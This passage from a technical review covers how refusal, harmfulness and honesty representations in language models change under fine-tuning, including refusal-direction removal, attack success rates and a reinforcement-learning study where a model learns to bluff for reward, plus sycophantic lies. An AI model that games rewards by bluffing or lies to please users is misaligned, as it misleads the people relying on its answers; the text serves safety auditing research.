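3. Find the plan with the lowest total cost. A plan is a table of amounts Pⱼₖ in which each row adds up to the old latent's mass and each column to the new latent's mass.
4. Read off two fractions for each pair. Pⱼₖ/aⱼ is the part of the old latent that goes to the new one, and Pⱼₖ/bₖ is the part of the new latent that comes from the old one.

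Suppose the old dictionary has only two latents, "harmful requests" and "dates", with equal mass. In the new dictionary, the first has split 70/30. The cheapest plan is:

| | Violence (0.35) | Fraud (0.15) | Dates (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (0.50) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Dates (0.50) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The fractions for the old harmfulness latent are 70% and 30%, and both children come entirely from it. A five-way split would show up as 20% going to each child, rather than as one latent disappearing and five unrelated ones appearing. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that chaining the plans gives the same answer as comparing the first and last dictionaries directly, provided features keep splitting cleanly from one checkpoint to the next. For example, if the violence latent later splits in half, both methods give 35%, 35% and 30%.

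They also prove a result for absorption in a simplified case with one general and one specific latent, whose strengths are proportional wherever both features are present. If the specific latent absorbs 20% of the general latent's energy, the plan moves 20% of its mass to the absorbing latent and 80% to what remains of the general one. This result requires costs based on activation similarity. With costs based on effects on the output, they construct a case in which the minimum-cost plan is the opposite extreme.

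An example from real SAEs shows why both fractions matter. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small model that writes children's stories. Two latents, each from a different SAE, fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of latent 21's mass went to latent 13, but that made up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass. If latent 21 were the earlier one, almost all of it would have a successor, but the successor would also respond to much else. If latent 13 were the earlier one, latent 21 would account for only about half of it, and an auditor would have to look for the rest. Matching the two latents one to one would hide this difference.

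### Transport between contexts

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport differently, to measure the distance between two latents. It represents each latent by the model's activations at the 500 tokens where the latent fires most strongly, and weights each activation by how strongly the latent fires there. The distance is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of activations into the other. Two latents can therefore be close even if they fire on different tokens, as long as the contexts are similar.

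Cao, Do and Thai used this to match each latent in one layer to the nearest latent in another layer of the same model. For neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B, a language model comparing descriptions of the matched latents judged 58.6% of the pairs similar, compared with 20.4% for matching by cosine similarity and 17.2% for SAE Match. Part of this advantage may come from the test, because the descriptions, like the matches, were based on tokens on which the latents fired. Replacing latents with their matches reconstructed the activations almost equally well under all three methods.

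An auditor could compare checkpoints this way by representing both dictionaries' latents with the earlier model's activations on the same text. But if a latent has split, the nearest new latent is only part of what replaced it. Suppose 70% of the old latent's weight is on violence contexts, 30% is on fraud contexts, and the two kinds are 10 apart. The old latent is then 3 from the violence child and 7 from the fraud child, so an auditor who searches for its nearest match finds only the violence child. Searching from each child may lead back to the parent, but the distances don't show how much of the parent each child accounts for.

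### What the transported fractions leave open

The plan must assign all of a latent's mass. If "harmful requests" vanished and an unrelated latent of equal mass appeared, the plan could move 100% of the old latent's mass to the new one at the maximum cost of 2. The auditor therefore has to read each fraction together with its cost. A fixed cutoff on cost brings back the earlier problem, because each child in an even five-way split has a cost of 1.11, so a cutoff of 1 would reject all five.

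Normalising the energies causes another problem when comparing checkpoints. Suppose a latent has a mass of 0.10, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged but doubles the dictionary's total energy. Its new mass is 0.05, so at least half of its old mass has to be matched to other latents. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same activations, where such a change in total energy is less likely. They extend one of their stability results to a version that doesn't require all the mass to be matched, and an audit would probably need a similar version.

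The answer also depends on a setting called the regularisation, ε. Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty of strength ε that favours plans that spread mass more widely. This makes the plan less sensitive to small errors in the costs, but it can blur the matches. They measured the blurring by comparing SAEs with themselves, where each latent's mass should stay where it is:

| Model and dictionary size | Mass that stays on the same latent, ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
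|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M, 64 latents | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-2 small, 3,072 latents | 81% | 34% |
| Pythia 160M, 3,072 latents | 29% | 15% |

For Pythia, even the lower setting moves 71% of the mass to the wrong latents when nothing has changed. An auditor should run this self-comparison before interpreting any fraction, and lower ε if the mass doesn't stay on the same latents. The 98.75% figure is fairly safe from this problem because it comes from TinyStories-1M at ε = 0.10.

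The fractions also depend on the test text. In TinyStories-1M, 91 of 120 fractions differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families, as did 55 to 73 of 120 in the larger models. A harmfulness latent could therefore seem to have one successor on requests about violence and another on requests about fraud.

The total cost can hide the loss of a rarely active latent. Across three larger models with two dictionary sizes each, latents with about 10% of the energy accounted for 28 to 40% of the total cost, while those with about 50% accounted for only 16 to 29%. The high-energy group contained at most 16 latents, which often fired on punctuation and common function words. On ordinary text, a harmfulness latent would usually belong to the low-energy group, where the dictionaries disagree most relative to the latents' energy. If its mass is 0.0001, losing it completely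 adds at most 0.0002 to the total cost, so an auditor should also report that latent's own fractions and costs.

A small test set can also give misleading confidence intervals. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated data in which one document in 200 was of a rare type with a large effect on the results. With 64 documents per sample, 145 of 200 samples contained no rare document, and the intervals missed the true value in all 145. Overall, the 95% intervals contained the true value 27.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% when each sample had 1,024 documents.

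Even accurate fractions of shared mass don't prove that two latents have the same meaning or equal effects on the output, as Suvorikova and colleagues state. For example, if every harmful request in the test set starts with "How do I", a latent for harm and a latent for that phrase could share most of their mass.

### When the children count as the survivor

An auditor can reasonably say that a feature survived a split if its children together do what it did. The natural test is to compare the parent with the whole set of children. In a clean split, the children's activations add up to the parent's on every input, so their sum has an activation similarity of 1 with the parent even if each child alone scores only 0.45.

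A simple sum doesn't work for absorption. The "dangerous chemistry" latent fired with strength 5 on the nerve-agent request, but only 0.6 of its direction was harmfulness, so it should count as 3. The auditor can instead fit a weighted sum of the candidate latents to the old latent's strength on half of the test prompts and check the fit on the other half. Enough latents could reproduce almost anything, so the fit should be clearly better than the fit from the same number of random latents with similar energy. If the old latent itself had gaps because of absorption, the auditor should fit the sum to the labels instead, as Chanin and colleagues did with their probes.

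A good average fit can hide a serious loss. For example, if the children reproduce 95% of the parent's energy and the missing 5% is all from requests about weapons, the auditor should report that loss separately. The share of each child's mass that comes from the parent also matters. A child that takes most of its mass from unrelated latents may help reproduce the parent, but its firing on a new input is poor evidence of harm.

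The auditor should then remove the children together and check whether this affects refusals as much as removing the parent did in the earlier model. Removing them one at a time could make each seem unimportant, as happened with the sleeper agent. If the children fire on the same inputs as the parent but removing them has a different effect, the information has survived but may no longer play the same role in refusal.

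The hardest case is a general concept replaced by a list of specific ones. Latents for violence, fraud and weapons might reproduce "harmful request" perfectly on a test set that contains only those three kinds of harm. But a model with only those three features might miss a request to stalk someone, which a model that recognised harm in general might catch. The auditor can check for this by leaving one kind of harm out when choosing and fitting the specific latents, then testing whether they still respond to it. If they don't respond but a probe fitted without that kind of harm does, the set of latents is incomplete and the model may still have the general feature. If both fail where the same tests succeeded on the earlier checkpoint, the auditor should report that the specific features survived and that there is no evidence the general one did.

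## What happens to refusal representations under fine-tuning

Several papers report that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, and some attribute the loss of safety to this drift. A study of 138 fine-tuned models finds that harmfulness remains as easy to read as before fine-tuning, even in models that answer most harmful requests. These findings can both be true because refusal and harmfulness are separate features, which researchers read at different tokens.

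### How far the refusal direction drifts

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. At successive checkpoints they recomputed the difference of means at every layer, using activations at the last token of the input, and took its cosine with the original direction. The direction drifted in all three models. The largest shift came in the first epoch, and the last five added little. The drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models. In Qwen it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep ones.

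A cosine can fall below 1 even when the model hasn't changed, because the direction depends on which prompts are sampled. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures this effect by resampling the prompts and recomputing the direction within one model. The cosines stayed above 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but were only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3 8B models. A cosine of 0.75 between two checkpoints would therefore be good evidence of drift in Llama, but could be sampling noise in those Qwen layers.

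Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, follow several refusal directions at once. From the original model they extract k perpendicular directions that mediate refusal, and call the set of their non-negative combinations a refusal cone. They then extract a new set from each later checkpoint in the same way and compute

drift = 1 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k

where the c's are the cosines of the principal angles between the old and new subspaces. Drift is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. Asif and Amiri also keep the original directions and measure how large a component the activations on harmful prompts have along them. The table shows both for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer:

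| Checkpoint | Drift of the subspace | Component along the original directions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 31% |
| 1000 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 41% |

The drift peaked halfway through the network, at 0.31 in layer 16, compared with 0.21 in layer 8 and 0.22 in layer 24. Du and colleagues found that it increased with depth in their Llama models. The training methods may explain the difference, since Asif and Amiri froze the weights here and trained small edits to the activations.

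Another of their measurements suggests the cone may capture more than refusal. In the original model, the cosine between an activation on a harmful prompt and its projection onto the refusal subspace averages 0.91, so about 83% of the activation's squared length lies in four dimensions. The strongest refusal directions Coalson and Hong found had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.08 with such activations. The four dimensions may therefore include a large component that all activations share, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Repeating the measurement on harmless prompts would show whether they do.

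### Holding the directions in place

If drift causes the loss of refusals, preventing the drift should preserve them. Du and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss. For every token of the training answers, it charges for any change in how far the activation lies along the original refusal direction. They tried a mild penalty throughout training, then a strong penalty in the early epochs only, and finally the strong early penalty with 1,000 safety examples added to the data. The table gives attack success rates on a set of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks:

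| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty early | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong penalty early, plus safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

The penalties reduced the drift with almost no loss of reasoning accuracy, but much of the damage remained, especially in Llama 3. The result in the last row is also partly due to the added safety examples, which cut the rate in Llama 2 to 35% without any penalty.

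Asif and Amiri penalise only the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. As they raised the penalty strength from 0 to 0.5, drift fell from 0.31 to 0.05 and the attack success rate fell from 41% to 7%, the same as in the original model. Average performance on useful tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. In a harsher test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. Attack success rates rose to 69–75% with ordinary LoRA training, compared with 1–2% under the penalty.

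These experiments are decent evidence that protecting the directions preserves refusal, but weaker evidence that drift causes refusal to fail. Any penalty that limits changes to activations also limits how much the model can change, which alone might preserve refusals. If the refusal subspace really contains most of each activation's length, penalising movement within it restricts the model broadly. An equally strong penalty on random directions would be a useful control.

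### Why drift is a poor measure of safety

A model's refusal direction can drift during fine-tuning even as the model refuses more often. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row: code, German summaries and science questions. To protect refusals, they added 500 safety examples to the training data for each task. In some runs, the model was trained on the safe answers supplied with those examples. In others, it was trained to reproduce the original model's output scores on those answers.

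On Mistral, training on the answers cut the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points relative to the original model. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, an increase of 53.4 points. Training to reproduce the original scores changed each rate by only about 5 points. The refusal direction rotated further in the runs trained on the answers, so an auditor who relied on its cosine with the original direction would have worried more about the model that refused more. On Llama, refusals after training on the answers mostly continued even when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the direction they had extracted from the same checkpoint. A new or backup refusal mechanism presumably produced those refusals.

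The original model's safety direction can still work after fine-tuning has made a model less safe. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eight published versions of Llama 3.2 1B, whose safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the original chat model's. They extracted a safety direction from the chat model and wrote it into the weights of these versions. The average score rose by about 8.5 points, more than the models had lost.

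### Harm recognition in 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the original model's way of separating harmful from harmless requests still worked after benign fine-tuning. They used eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five datasets, using three seeds per dataset, for 200 steps or 1,600 examples. This produced 120 fine-tuned models, and full fine-tuning of two of the originals added 18 more.

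On each original model they fitted linear probes at every layer, with 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models with 288 new requests of each kind. Since AUROC was already close to 1, they measured how far apart the scores were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

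retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

A retention of 1 means that the old probe separates the requests as well as it did before fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues took the median retention over the deeper layers. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models.

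At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 and AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every model, including a version of Ministral 8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models whose refusal had held. In the models with weakened refusal, the frozen probe with its original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. Most of the missed requests could still be distinguished from harmless ones, since AUROC at the template's last token never fell below 0.981. Their scores had moved towards the harmless side, while the scores of harmless requests stayed where they were.

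Models that lost more refusals also tended to lose more separation at the template's last token. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful answers and retention was −0.87 at that token, while there was no such relationship at the request's last token (0.16). Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the request's last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

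Fine-tuning changes the template's last token in any case, since it trains the model on answers that begin there. To see how much of the loss was of this general kind, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for an unrelated property, whether a request was longer than the median of its class. The table gives the median retention for this control and for two variations on the main test:

| Readout | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
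|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Same probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Refit harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen length probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The length probe also lost much of its separation at the template's last token, and somewhat more where refusal had weakened, so some of the fall to 0.38 is probably general disturbance. But the length probe lost more separation than the harmfulness probe where refusal held, and less where refusal weakened. Length retention also tracked refusal less reliably. For all eight original models, every version with weakened refusal had lower harmfulness retention than every version without it. The same was true of length retention for only two of the eight.

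The main reason for caution about whether harm recognition survives is how the probes performed on requests from new sources. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising the style of each. On requests from new sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary. After fine-tuning that weakened refusal, they retained a median of 84% of their separation at the request.

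The change at the template's last token happened early in training. Cao and colleagues examined intermediate checkpoints for one seed of each LoRA run. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, compared with 0.45 at the end. The share of harmful requests answered had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. These 25 steps cover 200 examples, about 1% of one epoch in Du and colleagues' experiment. If their models changed as quickly, most of the change would have happened long before a checkpoint saved after the first epoch.

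These conclusions cover supervised fine-tuning on English data, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues did not test reinforcement fine-tuning, and they do not claim that the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusals. They also tested a model that reasons before it answers, and its probes followed the same pattern. But fine-tuning on instruction data nearly stopped it from reasoning, so its refusal rates before and after fine-tuning were not comparable.

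It is also unclear which benign datasets weaken refusal. In this study the general instruction datasets usually did, while GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, did so in only one model. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.3% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, but Asif and Amiri report attack success rates of 34 to 39% for the same model after LoRA training on the same dataset. An auditor therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning run was safe from knowing which dataset it used.

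### How both findings can hold

Du and colleagues computed their refusal direction at the end of the input, where Cao and colleagues also found a large change. To check the connection, Cao and colleagues froze the original difference of means at each token and measured how much of its separation remained after fine-tuning. Where refusal had weakened, the difference at the template's last token, which is usually the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, kept a median of 0.43 of its separation, while the difference at the request's last token kept 1.01. So the refusal direction can drift while the model's activations a few tokens earlier still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

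A refusal direction recomputed at the template's last token can turn even if no feature has changed direction, so "drift" may be a misleading word. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by 8 along a refusal feature and by 4 along an unrelated one, such as topic. The difference of means is (8, 4). If fine-tuning shrinks the refusal difference to 2 and changes nothing else, the new difference of means is (2, 4), and its cosine with the old one is 0.8. The refusal feature still points in the same direction, but topic now has more influence on the estimate. An auditor should report the length of the difference of means along with its cosine, because a fall in length would reveal the shrinkage.

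Real models probably show both effects. In the models with weakened refusal, refitting the probe at the template's last token raised median retention from 0.38 to 0.67. The gain comes from information that fine-tuning had rearranged so that the old probe no longer detected it. The remaining shortfall is a loss of separation that a new linear probe doesn't recover.

Activations can also move a long way without harming a feature. In the models with weakened refusal, the typical activation at the request's last token moved by about half the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, mostly in directions that the frozen probe doesn't use. The probe performed as well at that token as it had before fine-tuning.

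### Tracking one feature and reporting the other

Harmfulness and refusal are easy to confuse because the same prompts reveal both. Harmless requests designed to look harmful can separate them. In the original models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47 to 83% of these harmless requests and 97 to 99% of harmful requests from new sources. The probe at the request's last token flagged only 1 to 6% of the harmless requests, but it also flagged only 27 to 51% of the harmful ones. The output of the probe at the template's last token is therefore closer to the model's inclination to refuse, while that of the probe at the request's last token is closer to what the request actually asks for.

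Suppose an auditor starts with a refusal direction computed at the template's last token. The direction works poorly after fine-tuning, so the auditor tries the request's last token instead, finds an AUROC of 0.999 and reports that the refusal feature has survived. This is an identity switch, because the auditor was tracking refusal and is now tracking harmfulness. The auditor could have reported the same thing about the Ministral model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

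The same confusion can cause a false alarm. An auditor who probes only the template's last token, and mistakes that probe for a harmfulness probe, would report that the model no longer detects harm. The developer might then try to train the model to detect harm when it still does. To prevent either mistake, the auditor should record each direction's token and layer, probe both tokens at every checkpoint, and report the results under separate names.

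### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may also be several features. Joad and colleagues found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, then used SAEs to find what those directions have in common. A small core of latents was active across the kinds of refusal. More latents appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as latents for legal disclaimers or for replies saying that the model doesn't understand. Combining the top latents for each kind reproduced its direction well, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97.

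They then removed directions and counted how many previously refused prompts the models answered. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any one of the 11 directions led the model to answer at most 14% of the prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds led it to answer 81%. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures were 39% and 70%. An auditor who removed only one kind's direction could therefore conclude that refusal no longer depends on a linear direction, when they would have found one by using a broader set of prompts.

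In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that the model can't answer. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one and an unanswerable question with an answerable one. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cos
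ine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The rest of each direction was specific to one kind of refusal and became prominent only in the last layers.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two directions, so these lengths follow from the cosines and are not additional evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of length 0.71.

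Three of the six models were versions that Son and colleagues had fine-tuned to refuse, first on unanswerable questions and then for safety. The cosine similarity between representations of the two kinds of refusal fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. This overlap therefore seems to survive training models to refuse, but training that weakens refusals, deliberately or by accident, might affect it differently.

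A large common part makes it hard to detect a partial loss by auditing one direction. Suppose the old safety direction has a common part of length 0.93, and fine-tuning removes everything specific to safety. The recomputed direction then contains only the common part, and its cosine with the old direction is 0.93. Most auditors would call that survival, even though the model may now represent only a general tendency to decline. A frozen probe can be misleading in a similar way. Probes that Son and colleagues fitted to safety refusals also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 81 to 86% accuracy. The reverse transfer was much weaker (58 to 63%).

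Tracking only one of several refusal directions can also hide a loss. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts activated Asif and Amiri's four refusal directions about equally. After ordinary fine-tuning, the first direction's share rose from 26% to 46%, while the total component shrank to 68% of its original size. By a rough calculation, activity along the first direction hardly changed, but activity along the other three fell by about 45 to 65%. An auditor who tracked only the first direction would have reported that refusal was intact. It is safer to compute a direction for each kind of refusal that matters, using the same prompts at every checkpoint, and to test separately whether removing that direction still stops that kind of refusal.

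## What happens to honesty and truthfulness representations

Researchers use "honesty" for three things. A model may represent whether a statement is true, it may represent that it is deceiving someone, and it may behave honestly by saying what it represents as true. Fine-tuning could change one of these without changing the others, so each needs its own test.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model told the truth. A general deception probe flagged the answer anyway, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role, but a probe designed to detect outright lies classified it correctly.

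### Truthfulness from base model to chat model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares truthfulness and refusal before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model. The truthfulness comparison uses the base and Instruct (chat) versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, plus a version of the Llama model that other researchers had trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only.

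Their truthfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones. For each of six sets of statements, they computed the direction from the other five, then tested it on that set as a probe and as a steering vector that switches the model's answer between TRUE and FALSE.

They scored steering as a share of the largest possible change. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages −0.8 on false statements, and steering raises it to 0.7. The highest possible value is 1, so the effect is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. The table compares the base model's direction with the Instruct model's own, with both applied to Llama Instruct:

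| Statements about | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

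The base direction did about as well as the model's own direction, and often slightly better. The same was true in the SFT model and in Mistral Instruct. The directions from the three Llama models also had high cosine similarities with one another. This is better evidence that the direction survived fine-tuning than a frozen probe alone could give, because the base direction both detects the distinction and changes the answer.

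Post-training also seems to have added something new. When Du, Li and colleagues copied activations carrying factual knowledge from the base model into the post-trained models, the knowledge almost always transferred, but copying in the opposite direction often failed.

### Refusal in the same models

Kissane and colleagues had already shown that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model. Du, Li and colleagues tested the reverse by putting the base model's refusal direction into chat models. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry":

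| Model | Harmful requests refused: unaltered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused: unaltered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

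The base model's refusal direction had little effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. But removing it from the Qwen model stopped most of its refusals, and adding it to the Llama SFT model caused refusals 85% of the time. The paper concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction, and the base direction did have a very low cosine similarity with the directions from the two post-trained Llama models. However, the effects of adding or removing the base direction vary more than this conclusion suggests.

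The comparison between refusal and truthfulness is also uneven. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it had much less refusal to measure. The three Llama refusal directions also came from different places in the prompt: the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model, and the last in the Instruct model. All three truthfulness directions came from the same token. Some of the low cosine similarity between the refusal directions may therefore reflect the different token positions.

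Most audits ask whether a chat model's refusals survive further fine-tuning, so the base model is also the wrong starting point for them. The SFT model's refusal direction worked much better in Llama Instruct, where removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless ones. Two developers trained these models separately from the same base, so this result doesn't show survival either. It does suggest that separate training runs can produce similar refusal directions, so a similar direction after fine-tuning could in principle have been relearned.

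### Truth and sycophantic lies

Plain statements about cities and animals are an easy test. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also studied sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. They fitted probes to ordinary true and false statements, then tested the probes on these lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

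A probe trained on the sycophantic lies worked well, so the chat models do represent them. Post-training had moved this representation away from the one for ordinary falsehood. A truthfulness direction can therefore still work on simple statements after post-training but be worse at detecting an important kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe fitted to one kind of truth will work on another. It explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A weighted version explained 98%:

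weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because the second axis hardly affects either score.

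The weighted cosine is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so comparing probes by their scores predicted transfer far better than comparing their directions. These comparisons were all within one model, but the formula would also work for comparing an old honesty probe with a refit one, with both applied to the later checkpoint's activations.

### Models that learned to bluff

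In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens inside a model when reinforcement learning makes it dishonest. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model logic problems in which it must determine whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list.

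The model received a reward of 1 for a valid proof, 0.6 for claiming "derivable" without one, and r for a valid list. If the goal doesn't follow, "derivable" is a bluff that always earns 0.6, while an honest answer earns r only if its list is valid. At the start, 77% of these lists were valid. With r = 0.466, an honest answer therefore earned 0.77 × 0.466 = 0.36 on average, less than a bluff, and after 40 training steps the model had stopped answering honestly on these problems. With r = 1.553, an honest answer earned 1.20 on average, and the model was still 99% honest after 100 steps.

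Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the goal was derivable. It was 99% accurate. They later applied it unchanged to the trained models and also fitted a new probe to each one. The table shows one run at each of five pay ratios, where the ratio is the initial average reward for an honest answer divided by the reward for a bluff:

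| Pay ratio | Honest answers on underivable problems | Refit probe's accuracy | Frozen probe's accuracy | Frozen probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.935 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 97.5% | 54.2% | 0.966 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| 2.00 | 99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

Ten runs on this version of the task ended in near-total bluffing. The frozen probe's accuracy in these runs was between 51% and 73%, but its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. It still largely ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, but the underivable problems' scores had moved past the old cutoff of zero, above which the probe labels a problem "derivable". Underivable problems had average scores between −18 and −9 in the honest models and between +2 and +13 in the bluffing models, still well below the averages for derivable problems (+22 to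 +27). Frozen harmfulness probes showed a similar shift at the template's last token.

The probe may have learned to detect both whether a goal is derivable and whether the model is about to say "derivable". The two nearly always coincided because the starting model answered almost all these problems correctly. If both contribute to the score, an underivable problem might score −5 (truth) − 8 (coming answer) = −13 before training, and −5 + 8 = +3 afterwards, when the model is about to say "derivable". That would explain the shift even if the representation of truth had not changed. Problems that the starting model gets wrong could separate the two contributions.

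A refit probe is harder to interpret when the model bluffs on every underivable problem, because it could be detecting either that the problem is underivable or that the model is about to bluff. The frozen probe is more informative because it was fitted on the starting model, which hardly ever bluffed.

Honesty also returned in some runs. In one, the share of honest answers on underivable problems fell to 6% at step 80 and rose to 68% by step 160. The frozen probe was 91% accurate at that point, so the model had probably not built a new representation of derivability.

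Supervised fine-tuning can similarly make a model less honest about what it doesn't know. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models more often invented answers instead of admitting ignorance, although probes could still separate questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Bottman and Oblomkov report that probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still do this without being refitted. Only 60 steps of further training restored much of the honest behaviour. This quick recovery suggests that the representation was intact but doesn't prove it, since Cao and colleagues saw large changes at the template's last token after only 25 steps.

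Reinforcement learning can degrade the information a probe detects. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model trained on a coding reward. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss, leaving the score at 0.792. The probe detected information written in the prompt, not honesty.

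### Training on wrong answers

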